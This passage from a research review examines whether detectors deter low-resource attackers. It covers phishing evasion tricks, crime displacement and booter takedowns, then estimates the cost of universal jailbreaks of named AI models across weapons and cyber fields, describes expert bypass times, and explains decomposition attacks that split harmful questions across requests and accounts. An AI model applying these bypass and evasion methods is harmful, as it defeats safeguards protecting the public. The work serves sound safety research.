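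About half of the 5,181 emails contained no link or other web content, so a filter that scans links would find nothing to scan. In one typical message, the sender posed as a partner company's billing department and demanded a quick reply about an unpaid bill. Another 1,551 emails led to a live phishing page, and 73% of these imitated the login page of one of the five companies.

The phishing pages showed more preparation than the blurred logos of 2022:

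- Of 1,267 emails designed to steal passwords, 943 led to pages behind Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that legitimate sites use to keep bots out. Security scanners are bots too, so many of them never see the phishing page.
- The median phishing domain was 24 days old when the email arrived, which helps against filters that distrust new domains.
- In 35 emails, a QR code contained stray characters before the web address. Phones ignored the characters, but two of three leading commercial filters missed the link in April 2024.
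- Pages linked from 103 emails shifted all their colours by four degrees, perhaps to confuse detectors that compare screenshots.

Discovering the QR-code flaw took skill, but copying a trick takes very little. One disguised script appeared on 38 domains, and a similar one on 57 others. Turnstile is free, and registering domains early requires waiting but little work, because a phisher can prepare many at once. Even so, phishers usually didn't wait long. Several security companies treat a domain as new for 90 days, but only 102 of the 522 domains aimed at the five companies were older than that, and some of those were legitimate sites that phishers had taken over.

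Boulila and colleagues see a shift towards small, carefully prepared campaigns. Domain lookup records support the claim that the campaigns are small, since domains behind a single reported email had a median of only 43 lookups in the previous 30 days. The evidence for careful preparation is weaker, because the filters had already removed about 100 million emails over the ten months, including ordinary spam, and the study doesn't examine how much effort went into those. Careful preparation may be common among phishers or rare but very effective.

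Turnstile protected 74% of the password-stealing pages in the sample. Every row of this table would produce that same figure, which shows how wide the range is.

| Share of all such phishing emails that use Turnstile | Chance of entering the sample, compared with emails that don't use it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26 times as high |
| 30% | 7 times as high |
| 50% | 3 times as high |
| 74% | The same |
| 90% | A third as high |

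The sample also includes only emails that an employee noticed and reported. Imitations of the company's own login page may be easier for staff to recognise, which would inflate the share of these imitations in the sample, and the most convincing emails may be missing.

Researchers who collect phishing pages automatically have the opposite problem, because they mostly see pages whose makers didn't hide them well. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. They examined 6,000 failures by hand and found mostly modest changes, such as a missing logo, different colours or no login form. However, they ran the detectors after the pages were made, so the phishers may never have faced these detectors, and a missing logo may have been carelessness.

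Ji and colleagues' crawler also reached only 6.1 million of 15.7 million reported addresses. They attribute the gaps to server shutdowns and network errors, but some of the missing pages may have been hidden from the crawler. It used Selenium, a common tool for automating browsers. When Boulila and colleagues tested a version of Selenium modified to avoid detection, it failed all three of their bot checks.

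### How far a few seconds of editing goes

In a laboratory, researchers can count failed attacks as well as successful ones. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) built 18 phishing detectors and tested each against 12 attacks, repeating the experiment 50 times. The easiest attacks changed a page's address or HTML, which took seconds and a few lines of code, and they required no queries. The attacker in these cases knew only some of the features that phishing detectors usually examine.

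The strongest low-effort attack weakened five of the six detectors that used all the available features. The paper gives the typical loss as 3–10%, but the results varied widely. On one set of pages, a simple statistical model went from catching 86% of phishing pages to 36%, while two stronger models fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other set, one detector showed no significant loss (*p* = 0.22). Some changes backfired. A detector that used only web addresses went from catching 56% of pages to about 84%, because the attacker's guesses made the addresses look more suspicious.

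If a few seconds of editing lowers a detector's detection rate from 95% to 80%, 200 of every 1,000 phishing pages get through instead of 50, which is four times as many. Perfect evasion would raise that number at most another fivefold. *SpacePhish* cites an earlier attack on a detector in the Chrome browser that needed more than 24 hours of constant queries, and the operator could undo such work by retraining the detector. A phisher who can copy pages almost for free might do better to put up five times as many instead. As with the interchangeable pictures discussed earlier, this helps only if the attacker doesn't need a particular page to get through.

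### Has AI made elaborate evasion common?

Language models now do some of the work that attackers used to avoid. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which software searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a tailored email. The tailored emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, at minimal cost. The experiment did not test whether the emails evaded detectors, but it shows how much attackers could gain from tailoring emails, which now takes little effort.

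Many real attackers don't seem to personalise their phishing emails much. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares emails that language models wrote from people's social media posts with real ones from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports. Even the real emails that counted as targeted scored only 8.6% for personalisation, against 75% to 92% for the model-written ones. Language models also did the scoring, and some of the real emails may have had AI help. Emails tailored to a single person may also be less likely to end up in the group's collection.

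*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of attackers' own use of AI. It estimates that by April 2025, language models had written at least 51% of spam and 14% of emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the data consisted of unsolicited and malicious emails going back to February 2022, and the researchers trained classifiers to recognise AI-written text.

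Attackers used the models to polish their writing and to produce several versions of the same message. Hao told Columbia Engineering that they were mainly improving quality, not changing their strategies. Rewording a message is still a form of evasion that takes little effort, because it helps against filters that look for repeated text. By spring 2025, AI had made rewording easier for many spammers, but there was no sign of a general move to elaborate evasion.

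The estimate covers only the text of emails, so it would not count attackers who use AI to write scripts that hide phishing pages or to test evasions automatically. Riot now sees cheats made by people with AI coding agents, which suggests that this kind of work has become easier too. There appears to be no comparable measurement of how often attackers have used such agents against detectors since April 2025.

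### Why the visible attacks are simple

Attackers may use simple methods because they dislike work or because simple methods earn enough. Both are true in the model of Allodi and colleagues, where the attacker avoids work for as long as the old exploit pays. When a simple method stops working, attackers who are unwilling to do more give up, while those who hadn't needed to do more try harder.

None of the samples above includes data on how attackers respond to such a failure. The businesses in the Instagram experiment tried harder when Instagram blocked them, but they had customers to keep. Phishers who register domains weeks before using them may also be responding to stricter filters.

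The effort attackers make now is only the minimum they would be willing to make, so it doesn't show how much would deter them. Suppose a phisher spends $50 on a campaign that brings in $2,000. The phisher spends $50 because that is enough, and could pay far more before losing money, so a defence that added $100 to the cost would not necessarily end the campaign. A beginner whose equally simple $50 campaign brings in $60 would stop, because the extra $100 would make it lose money.

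Skilled evasions may also be common but go unseen. Suppose phishers make 500 pages with simple tricks and 500 with skilled ones, and a detector sends analysts the pages it is unsure about, which are 20% of the simple pages but only 1% of the skilled ones. Analysts would receive 100 simple pages and 5 skilled ones, and might conclude that skilled evasion is rare when it accounts for half of all attempts.

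The emails studied by Boulila and colleagues partly fill this gap because they had passed the filters. Most of the tricks in them were still free or easy to copy. The emails don't cover attacks that also fooled the recipients, but such attacks are harder to hide in large numbers, since someone who steals thousands of passwords has thousands of victims who may complain. Unseen skill is therefore more plausible in targeted attacks than in mass attacks. Lower-resource attackers would mostly have to buy such skill from a toolmaker, and defenders have many chances to notice a tool that sells widely.

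All the field data come from people who went through with an attack. Someone who decided against attacking a detector, or gave up before sending anything, leaves no email, web page or attack signature to count. The number of simple attacks therefore can't show how many people the detectors have deterred.

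## Do blocked attackers give up, adapt or move elsewhere?

Researchers can learn more about deterrence by comparing attacks before and after an operator strengthens its detector than by studying a sample of attacks that went ahead. But the operator's records cover only attacks on that operator. To learn whether attackers gave up, a study also has to count attacks on other firms, attacks that use other methods and, when a hosted AI model has blocked someone, attacks that use models anyone can download.

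Suppose three firms face the same attackers, and firm A installs a new detector.

| Firm | Attacks per month before | Attacks per month after |
|---|---|---|
| A, with the new detector | 1,000 | 400 |
| B | 500 | 800 |
| C | 500 | 800 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Suppose firms A and B each face 1,000 attacks, and a new detector at A causes 600 of A's attacks to move to B. A would report a 60% fall in attacks, although the total hasn't changed. Using B as a comparison group makes the error worse. Attacks on B rose by 60%, so an analyst who assumed A would otherwise have followed the same trend would expect 1,600 attacks on A and credit the detector with preventing 1,200. To avoid this error, the comparison group has to consist of firms that the displaced attackers don't move to.

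A good comparison group can also reveal deterrence that doesn't show in the total. If attacks in a separate market grew by 20% over the same months, the expected total for the three firms would be 2,400. A had 800 fewer attacks than expected, while B and C together had 400 more. So half of the attacks that A avoided moved to the other firms, and the other half didn't happen.

The study also has to last long enough to distinguish deterrence from a pause, because attackers may take weeks to notice a defence and months to get around it. In a longer study, however, unrelated changes, such as a new attack tool, are more likely to affect the results, and researchers can lose track of the attackers. The Instagram study, for example, never established whether the one business that stopped selling had reopened under another name.

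### How fraudsters and spammers responded to detectors

Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, in *Displacing big data*, describe how criminals reacted to systems that learn from large amounts of data about customers and past crimes. They draw on their own research into online crime, including posts on criminal forums. The last column of the table classifies each reaction as displacement or as adaptation, in which the attacker keeps the target and changes the attack to get past the defence.

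| Defence | What criminals did next | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection for card payments for airline tickets | Stole loyalty points, phished travel agents for their booking logins and took over business accounts | Displacement to other methods |
| Fraud detection at large ticket sellers | Bought from small travel agencies | Displacement to other targets |
| Checks that a buyer's location, browser and language match the cardholder's | Copied the cardholder's settings and connected from a nearby internet address | Adaptation |
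| Checks on risky online orders | Placed a harmless order, then contacted the seller to change it | Adaptation |
| Spam filters that learn from users' reports | Voted that their own spam was legitimate | Adaptation |
| Antivirus software that recognises known malware | Compressed the malware to hide its contents, or altered its structure | Adaptation |
| Removal of phishing websites | Moved to new domains and more tolerant hosts, and imitated other brands | Adaptation and displacement |

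The airline case shows several rounds of adaptation. Fraudsters booked shortly before departure, so that the plane would leave before anyone could confirm the fraud with the cardholder's bank. They also booked each leg separately. When one-way tickets became a warning sign, they began adding return flights that they might never take. A defence that makes an attack more expensive deters attackers only if they have to pay the expense themselves, and these fraudsters charged the return flights to someone else's card.

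Displaced crime can fall on smaller businesses, as the move to small travel agencies shows. An airline that counted only its own losses would have missed this shift. One forum post recommended targeting "smaller companies" because they couldn't afford the extra fraud detection. Such companies are also less able to absorb losses, and some small family firms have closed because of fraud.

These cases show where attackers can go but not how many went there. Hutchings and colleagues don't count attacks before and after each defence, and people who gave up have no reason to write tutorials on getting past fraud checks. The tutorials can help lower-resource attackers, because a beginner can follow instructions that someone else worked out through a lot of trial and error. A few forum users suggested that others take jobs at fraud-detection companies or pay employees for information as a shortcut.

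### Metal detectors and chip cards

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) also examined whether terrorists switched to other types of attack, using quarterly counts of several types of international attack from 1968 to 1988. Their model let each type's count depend on recent counts of the others, and they tested whether the counts shifted when a new policy began.

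Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors, while kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. The University of Alabama, where Enders worked, describes the substitution as one for one. CrimeSolutions, a U.S. government database of crime-prevention research, gives a pooled estimate of about 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per period after increases in airport security, and no significant effect on the combined total. The total may still have risen or fallen modestly. According to a Public Safety Canada summary, there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

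The counts also treat a hijacked airliner and the kidnapping of one person as equal. If terrorists switch from hijackings to kidnappings, the number of attacks stays the same but far fewer people are in danger. Attackers who switch from one type of harmful content to another may likewise reduce or increase the harm, depending on the content.

Metal detectors, like machine-learning detectors, block one method but leave the attacker's goal intact. But terrorists don't need to make a profit, so higher costs are less likely to make them quit. They may also have the organisation to plan a kidnapping instead. An amateur spammer has a weaker motive and fewer other skills, so assuming one-for-one substitution probably overstates how many lower-resource attackers would switch methods.

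Payment cards are a closer match, because the attackers want money and can use the same stolen card in different ways. A thief who copies the magnetic stripe can make a duplicate card to use in shops, while an online purchase needs only the number, expiry date and security code. A chip makes the duplicate harder to use but doesn't protect a number typed into a website. British card fraud moved to other channels after banks required PINs. The size of that move is hard to judge from fraud totals, because online shopping was also growing and would have brought more online fraud anyway. A proper test would compare fraud per pound spent, in shops and online, between countries that introduced chips at different times.

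### Police action against attack-for-hire services

Attack-for-hire websites, or "booters", sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars and customers need little technical skill, so many of them are lower-resource attackers. They include gamers who want to knock an opponent offline and teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam.

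In December 2018, police seized the domains of 15 of these services. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) modelled weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and the time of year. They estimate that attacks fell by 32% for ten weeks. Attacks on victims in the United States fell by 49%, but attacks on France did not detectably change, perhaps because it has its own French-language services. An earlier seizure, of Webstresser in April 2018, cut attacks by 21% for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

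APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a separate analysis of the December 2018 seizures, is less favourable. It reports that one service had a spare domain ready, and that this domain was among the million most popular websites three days after the seizure. It concludes that seizing the websites did not help victims.

In a larger operation in December 2022, police seized 48 services, about half of those operating at the time. In a second round in May 2023, they seized 11, nine of which had reopened after the first. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the seized sites, their replacements and the number of attacks worldwide. Of the first 48, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 from the second round returned, after a median of 42 hours.

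The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, even though the replacement sites had 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. A study of the seized services alone would therefore have overstated the operation's success. The second round had no clear effect. Many customers already knew where else to look, as about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited another one. Smaller new services took over the lost business, rather than the two largest surviving ones.

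Even the six-week fall may not have been entirely due to the police. Attacks often drop around Christmas, and Vu and colleagues also estimated the change for the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. The percentages below come from their models, which measure each change against the expected trend for the time of year.

| Source of attack counts | December 2022, with takedown | Christmas 2021, without takedown |
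|---|---|---|
| Cambridge researchers' decoy servers | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot, another set of decoy servers | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, for the type of attack booters mostly use | −16% | −18% |
| The services' own published counts | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much over an ordinary Christmas as over the Christmas of the takedown. Vu and colleagues still think the takedown probably contributed, because 2022 is the only year with a significant fall in all four sources, but they treat their estimates of its effect as an upper bound. The attack data end in June 2023, about six months after the first round of takedowns and eight weeks after the second.

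The number of attacks can also recover without every attacker coming back. If 10,000 customers each order three attacks a week and 4,000 quit, the total recovers when the remaining 6,000 order five each. Vu and colleagues see signs that some people did quit. Twenty-three of the services never reopened, one operator tried to sell the source code, and forum users became more worried about arrest. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) says it would be a win in itself if the services stopped being casual tools for teenagers and gamers.

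The supply of DDoS services has survived so far. NightmareStresser lost a domain in the 2022 operation, but *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that it was used in hundreds of attacks between then and September 2026, when the U.S. Justice Department seized it again. Police had seized more than 50 other domains in April 2026. No one appears to have evaluated yet how either 2026 operation affected the number of attacks.

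Closing a place where attack services advertised cost less than the seizures and worked at least as well. Hack Forums closed its section for denial-of-service-for-hire services in October 2016, and Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks, longer than after any of the police actions they studied. The services were still running, but newcomers had more trouble finding them.

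The other measure was a set of search advertisements that Britain's National Crime Agency ran from December 2017 to June 2018. People in the UK who searched for these services saw a warning that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British victims grew through 2017 and then levelled off, while attacks on American victims grew faster than before. The United States is a good comparison because its attackers use many of the same English-language services but didn't see the advertisements. Britain has about a sixth as many attacks as the United States, so even if some British attackers had switched to American victims, they could hardly have caused the American rise.

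The effect lasted about as long as the advertising, which cost a few thousand pounds. This is some of the best evidence that lower-resource attackers can be deterred, but the advertising warned people who may have thought the services were legal that they could be prosecuted, rather than making attacks more expensive or difficult. A detector that requires another hundred queries doesn't change an attacker's mind in this way, although a clear warning on the first flagged query might.

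The takedowns are most relevant to attackers who rent their tools. Seizing a booter is like closing a service that tests malware or sells ready-made evasions, because customers have to find another supplier. The booter results suggest that this takes weeks if other suppliers are still easy to find.

### Visible and hidden defences

Lojack, a car-theft tracker, has been used as both a visible defence and a hidden one, so the two can be compared. The radio device is concealed inside a car and stays silent until the owner reports a theft, then helps the police find the car. In the United States, thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. In Mexico, Ford put it in certain new models in four states and advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid.

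Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied the Mexican programme using insurance records of thefts from 1999 to 2004. The risk of theft fell by 48% for protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models rose by 52% in states without the tracker, or about 22 more a year, so about 18% of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere. Most of the increase was in nearby states (within 320 kilometres), where the risk rose by 156%.

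Those other states would have been a poor comparison group, for the same reason as firm B in the earlier example. The 48% fall would have looked like a 66% fall if measured against a 52% rise. Gonzalez-Navarro instead compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for local trends. The results were similar when he used only the most distant states as a comparison group.

The displacement was probably limited because many thieves were stealing for parts. A workshop that needs parts for a particular Ford can't use parts from another model, and bringing the same model from a distant state takes time and money. A spammer who moves to another website doesn't face these limits, unless the evasion works only on the original site's detector.

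The 18% covers only the displacement that Gonzalez-Navarro could clearly detect. Before the programme, thieves in the protected states stole almost 3,900 cars of other models a year, so even a small percentage change would involve many cars. He estimates that these thefts fell by 298, but the margin of error includes a rise of about 165, which would exceed the 119 thefts prevented. Convictions for all kinds of theft rose by about 10% in those states, which could be due to chance, more arrests of car thieves or a switch to other kinds of theft.

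Criminologists nevertheless expected partial displacement. Gonzalez-Navarro cites work by Eck (1993) that predicted it, and a review by Hesseling (1994) to show that evidence of crime moving from place to place had been hard to find. Some prevention measures have the opposite effect and also protect neighbours who took no precautions.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in American cities where the Lojack tracker was available, and fell less in the rest of the state. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* puts the fall at 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area, and reports that every three trackers prevented about one theft a year. Only around 2% of cars had a tracker, but thieves had to treat every car as possibly protected, so drivers without one benefited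 too. Other crimes did not change appreciably.

Ayres and Levitt contrast this with visible precautions such as barbed wire and deadbolts, which may send burglars to a less protected house. In the weakest-target game described earlier, better protection only diverts the attacker to another player. The incentives favour visible defences over hidden ones. Too few people buy hidden trackers because the buyer receives less than a tenth of the benefit, whereas the owner of a visible defence keeps the benefit and may pass some of the harm to others.

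Mexico also provides some evidence that protection can deter thieves when only some cars have it and thieves can't tell which. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service. Only 60% did, and thieves couldn't see who had stopped. The reduction in theft risk was 51% in the first year and 44% in the second, so the lapsed subscriptions made little difference. An operator might similarly discourage attackers by applying an expensive extra check to a random share of accounts, provided attackers can't tell which ones.

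How small that share can be depends on what attackers lose if caught. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, assumes that a thief steals a car if

payment × (1 − *P*) − loss from prison × *P* ≥ cost of the theft

where *P* is the chance of being caught. Suppose a thief gets 500 dollars for a car, the theft takes 100 dollars' worth of effort, and going to prison would be as bad as losing 20,000 dollars. The theft stops being worthwhile once *P* reaches about 2%. Now suppose a spammer buys an account for a dollar and earns five dollars from it unless the detector stops it first. The spammer risks only the account, so *P* has to reach 80% before the attack stops paying.

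A hidden tracker in 2% of cars can therefore deter thieves, but a hidden detector on 2% of websites would barely affect spammers. Spammers can also learn from being caught. Unlike a thief in prison, a spammer who loses an account can open another and begin to work out which sites have the detector. Once spammers know, they move their spam to the other sites, as they would if the detector were visible.

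## Do query and validation costs keep novices from misusing AI models?

Companies that offer AI models online train them to refuse harmful requests, and several add separate detectors that check what the user sends and what the model writes back. They may suspend or ban an account that keeps triggering these detectors. The detectors have to stop people who want to build weapons as well as people who want money.

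Companies worry most about a reusable bypass, usually called a universal jailbreak, that gets the model to answer most harmful questions in a field. Its user doesn't have to find a new bypass for each question.

### From hours of evasion to an estimate of harm

Tests of these safeguards usually report how often they fail or how long they hold out. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a company could turn such results into an estimate of harm. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The hypothetical company proceeds in five steps:

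1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered.
2. A red team (people paid to attack the safeguards) tries to get the answers. The company plots the time each member spends on evasion against the number of requests fulfilled, and a partly useful answer counts as a fraction.
3. The company adds time for bans. It doesn't ban the red team, but tells members when it would have done so and adds the time a novice would need to get a new account. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.
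4. Experts estimate how long novices persist, and how their chance of success grows with time, both with no AI model and with an unprotected one.
5. The company combines the two sets of results.

The last step treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice with an unprotected model sends *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Evading the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days. So the chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards equals the chance after *r*/*Q* days without them. The expected harm per year is then:

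attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success, given how long novices persist

The company subtracts the harm it would expect without the model. The remainder is the model's contribution, and the company releases the model only if that contribution is below a threshold.

Suppose 100 novices a year try to misuse a model, and each would send two requests a day if the model had no safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds a day per request, two requests take three days instead of one, so a novice needs 60 days to do what would otherwise take 20. All the figures in this table are invented.

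| Novice gives up after | Number of novices | Chance of success, no AI model | Unprotected model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10 | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.35 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

The unprotected model adds 3.75 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.45, or 88% fewer. If 30 novices instead persist for 180 days, 20 for 60 days and 50 for 20 days, the protected model with the same safeguards adds 1.0 success a year, more than twice as many as before.

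Of all the inputs to the risk estimate, only the evasion time comes from testing the safeguards. Experts have to judge how many people attempt an attack, how long they persist, how much damage a success does and how likely success is without AI. Tests of the model can inform the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared non-experts who used AI with others who had only the internet. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the AI users had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. A feasible protocol is still far from a successful attack, so someone has to guess how likely the remaining steps are to succeed. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

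The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, so it captures only novices who start and then run out of patience. It leaves out people whom the safeguards discourage from starting and those whom a well-known bypass would encourage to start.

### The price of a reusable bypass

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate how much an attacker would spend to find a reusable bypass. In July 2026 their organisation, FAR.AI, tested 1,500 combinations of known techniques on four leading models, using harmful requests from five fields. A combination counted as a reusable bypass in a field if it worked on at least 75% of that field's 72 requests.

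The estimated cost is roughly the price of one test multiplied by the number of tests per candidate and the number of candidates the attacker tries before one works. Timm and colleagues calculate it for two attackers. One screens each candidate on 8 requests and runs the full test of 103 requests only if at least half succeed. The other runs the full test on every candidate.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
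|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, screening | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, full testing | $719 | over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full testing | $3,300 | over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5, either | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
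| GPT-5.6 Sol, either | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

"Over $14,200" means that no combination worked. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding a bypass of this kind, if one exists, would cost at least that much. The real cost could be far higher, and there may be no such bypass.

Where a bypass existed, screening candidates first reduced the testing needed to find it by a factor of 5 to 11. If 1 candidate in 20 survives the screen, an attacker runs an average of about 13 tests per candidate instead of 103. As with the evasions discussed earlier, validation takes a lot of effort only if the attacker does it inefficiently.

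A novice with $30,000 could afford every price in the table, but the prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software and its collection of techniques. Without them, a novice would need more money or much more time. Expert help reduces the money or time needed. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were reusable bypasses for Grok 4.5 in at least one field, compared with 385 of 500 that an experienced tester put together. The automated grader missed about a quarter of the harmful answers that human reviewers recognised, so the true prices may be somewhat lower.

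These estimates cover usage fees but not lost accounts. A candidate that fails a quarter of its 103 tests produces about 26 failures. If each failure counted as a flag and an account lasted seven flags, the full test would use up about four accounts. Replacing them costs almost nothing where a phone number is enough to open an account, but losing them could stop a novice where the company checks official identity documents.

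Newer models have appeared since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of AI models, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, the first success would take about 18 attempts on average with Gemini and 71 with GPT. Each success would be a single break, which is much less useful than a reusable bypass. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public competitions, so a novice's own attempts would probably fail more often.

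### How long experts need

Skilled people can succeed where a search through known techniques fails. By December 2025, AISI had found a reusable bypass for every system it had tested. Its report compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert defeated the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known flaw. The second took more than seven hours and required a new bypass.

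More recent figures concern cyber attacks. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. Yet Timm and colleagues found no reusable bypass for the same model, even with an expert choosing the combinations. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,200 floor. OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's test, which may explain part of the difference. The leaderboard also excludes searches that adapt to the model's answers, as an expert's would.

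AISI then tested the next version, GPT-5.6, before its launch. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found reusable cyber bypasses in every round, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

Developing an attack on the best-protected models used to take experts minutes and now takes them hours, though not weeks. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a comparable attack, but not every novice has to develop one.

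### One finder and many users

As with the ready-made evasions discussed earlier, people who use someone else's bypass don't have to find it themselves. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and a thousand people use it, that works out to about 25 seconds of work per user.

FAR.AI found an extreme case in May 2026, when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public bypass for the previous version worked unchanged on the new one. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested.

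Companies with stronger safeguards fix them faster. Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the published versions. A bypass posted on a public forum reaches novices and the company's staff at about the same time. One sold privately may work for longer, but a novice has to find a seller, pay, and trust that it works.

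In the example of the 100 novices, a free bypass that worked all year would raise the expected number of successes from 0.8 back to 4.1. How long a bypass goes unrepaired therefore matters more than how many hours it took to find. Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a reusable bypass suddenly appears. The risk takes three months to cross the company's threshold, because novices still need time to carry out their plans, so a company that responds within a month stays below it. The three-month figure depends on the simulation's assumed inputs and on the assumption that news of the bypass doesn't attract more attackers.

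The hypothetical company updates its detectors every 24 hours with newly discovered bypasses. It pays people who report bypasses, and it buys others on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might spend. Buying removes cheap bypasses from sale, but it also gives sellers a reason to look for more.

A severity rating should separate the effort of finding a bypass from the effort of using it, because the two can differ greatly. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity scale for bypasses. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the scale includes how easy a bypass is to deploy, its scope, and the capability it gives an attacker. A bypass that took months to find could therefore still rate as severe if a beginner could use it in a minute.

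### Tracking a user across requests

Some people don't need to bypass a model's safeguards because none of their requests looks harmful alone. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

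Brown and colleagues wrote 50 difficult biology questions that well-protected models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weaker model split each question into harmless-looking parts for GPT-5 to answer and then combined the answers, the figure rose to 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so lucky guesses account for some of the correct answers. Each question took at most twelve requests to GPT-5, too few for a per-query price to deter anybody.

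The researchers then tested whether detectors could recognise such requests. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An existing detector had an AUC of 0.60 on single requests, and 0.76 after training on examples of this attack.

Their alternative keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest ones, because an attacker can displace the latest ones by sending harmless requests, as with the image detectors that remembered past queries. Even the better version produced many more false positives when the attacker added enough harmless requests.

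An AUC of 0.86 is too low for automatic bans. If the scores of honest and harmful users follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest users catches about 21% of harmful ones. With a million users, 100 of them harmful, the company would catch about 21 and wrongly flag about 10,000. It could respond to a flag with something milder than a ban. OpenAI, for example, has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

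User-level tracking works only if the company can link a person's requests to one stable identity. If an attacker spreads twelve requests over twelve accounts, each history contains only one request, and the company has nothing to combine. At 26 cents per phone verification, the extra accounts cost about three dollars. Strong identity checks would make this much harder, so user-level tracking and identity checks are more effective together than separately.

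### Moving to another model

A novice blocked by one company's model can try another's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that AI is only as safe as its weakest model, since testers bypassed the safeguards of two of the four models for under $300 each. Claude Fable 5's strong safeguards do little to stop a novice interested in chemical weapons or cyber attacks if Grok 4.5 is capable enough for the task. In biology, though, testers found no reusable bypass for any of the four models, so a novice would gain nothing by switching among them.

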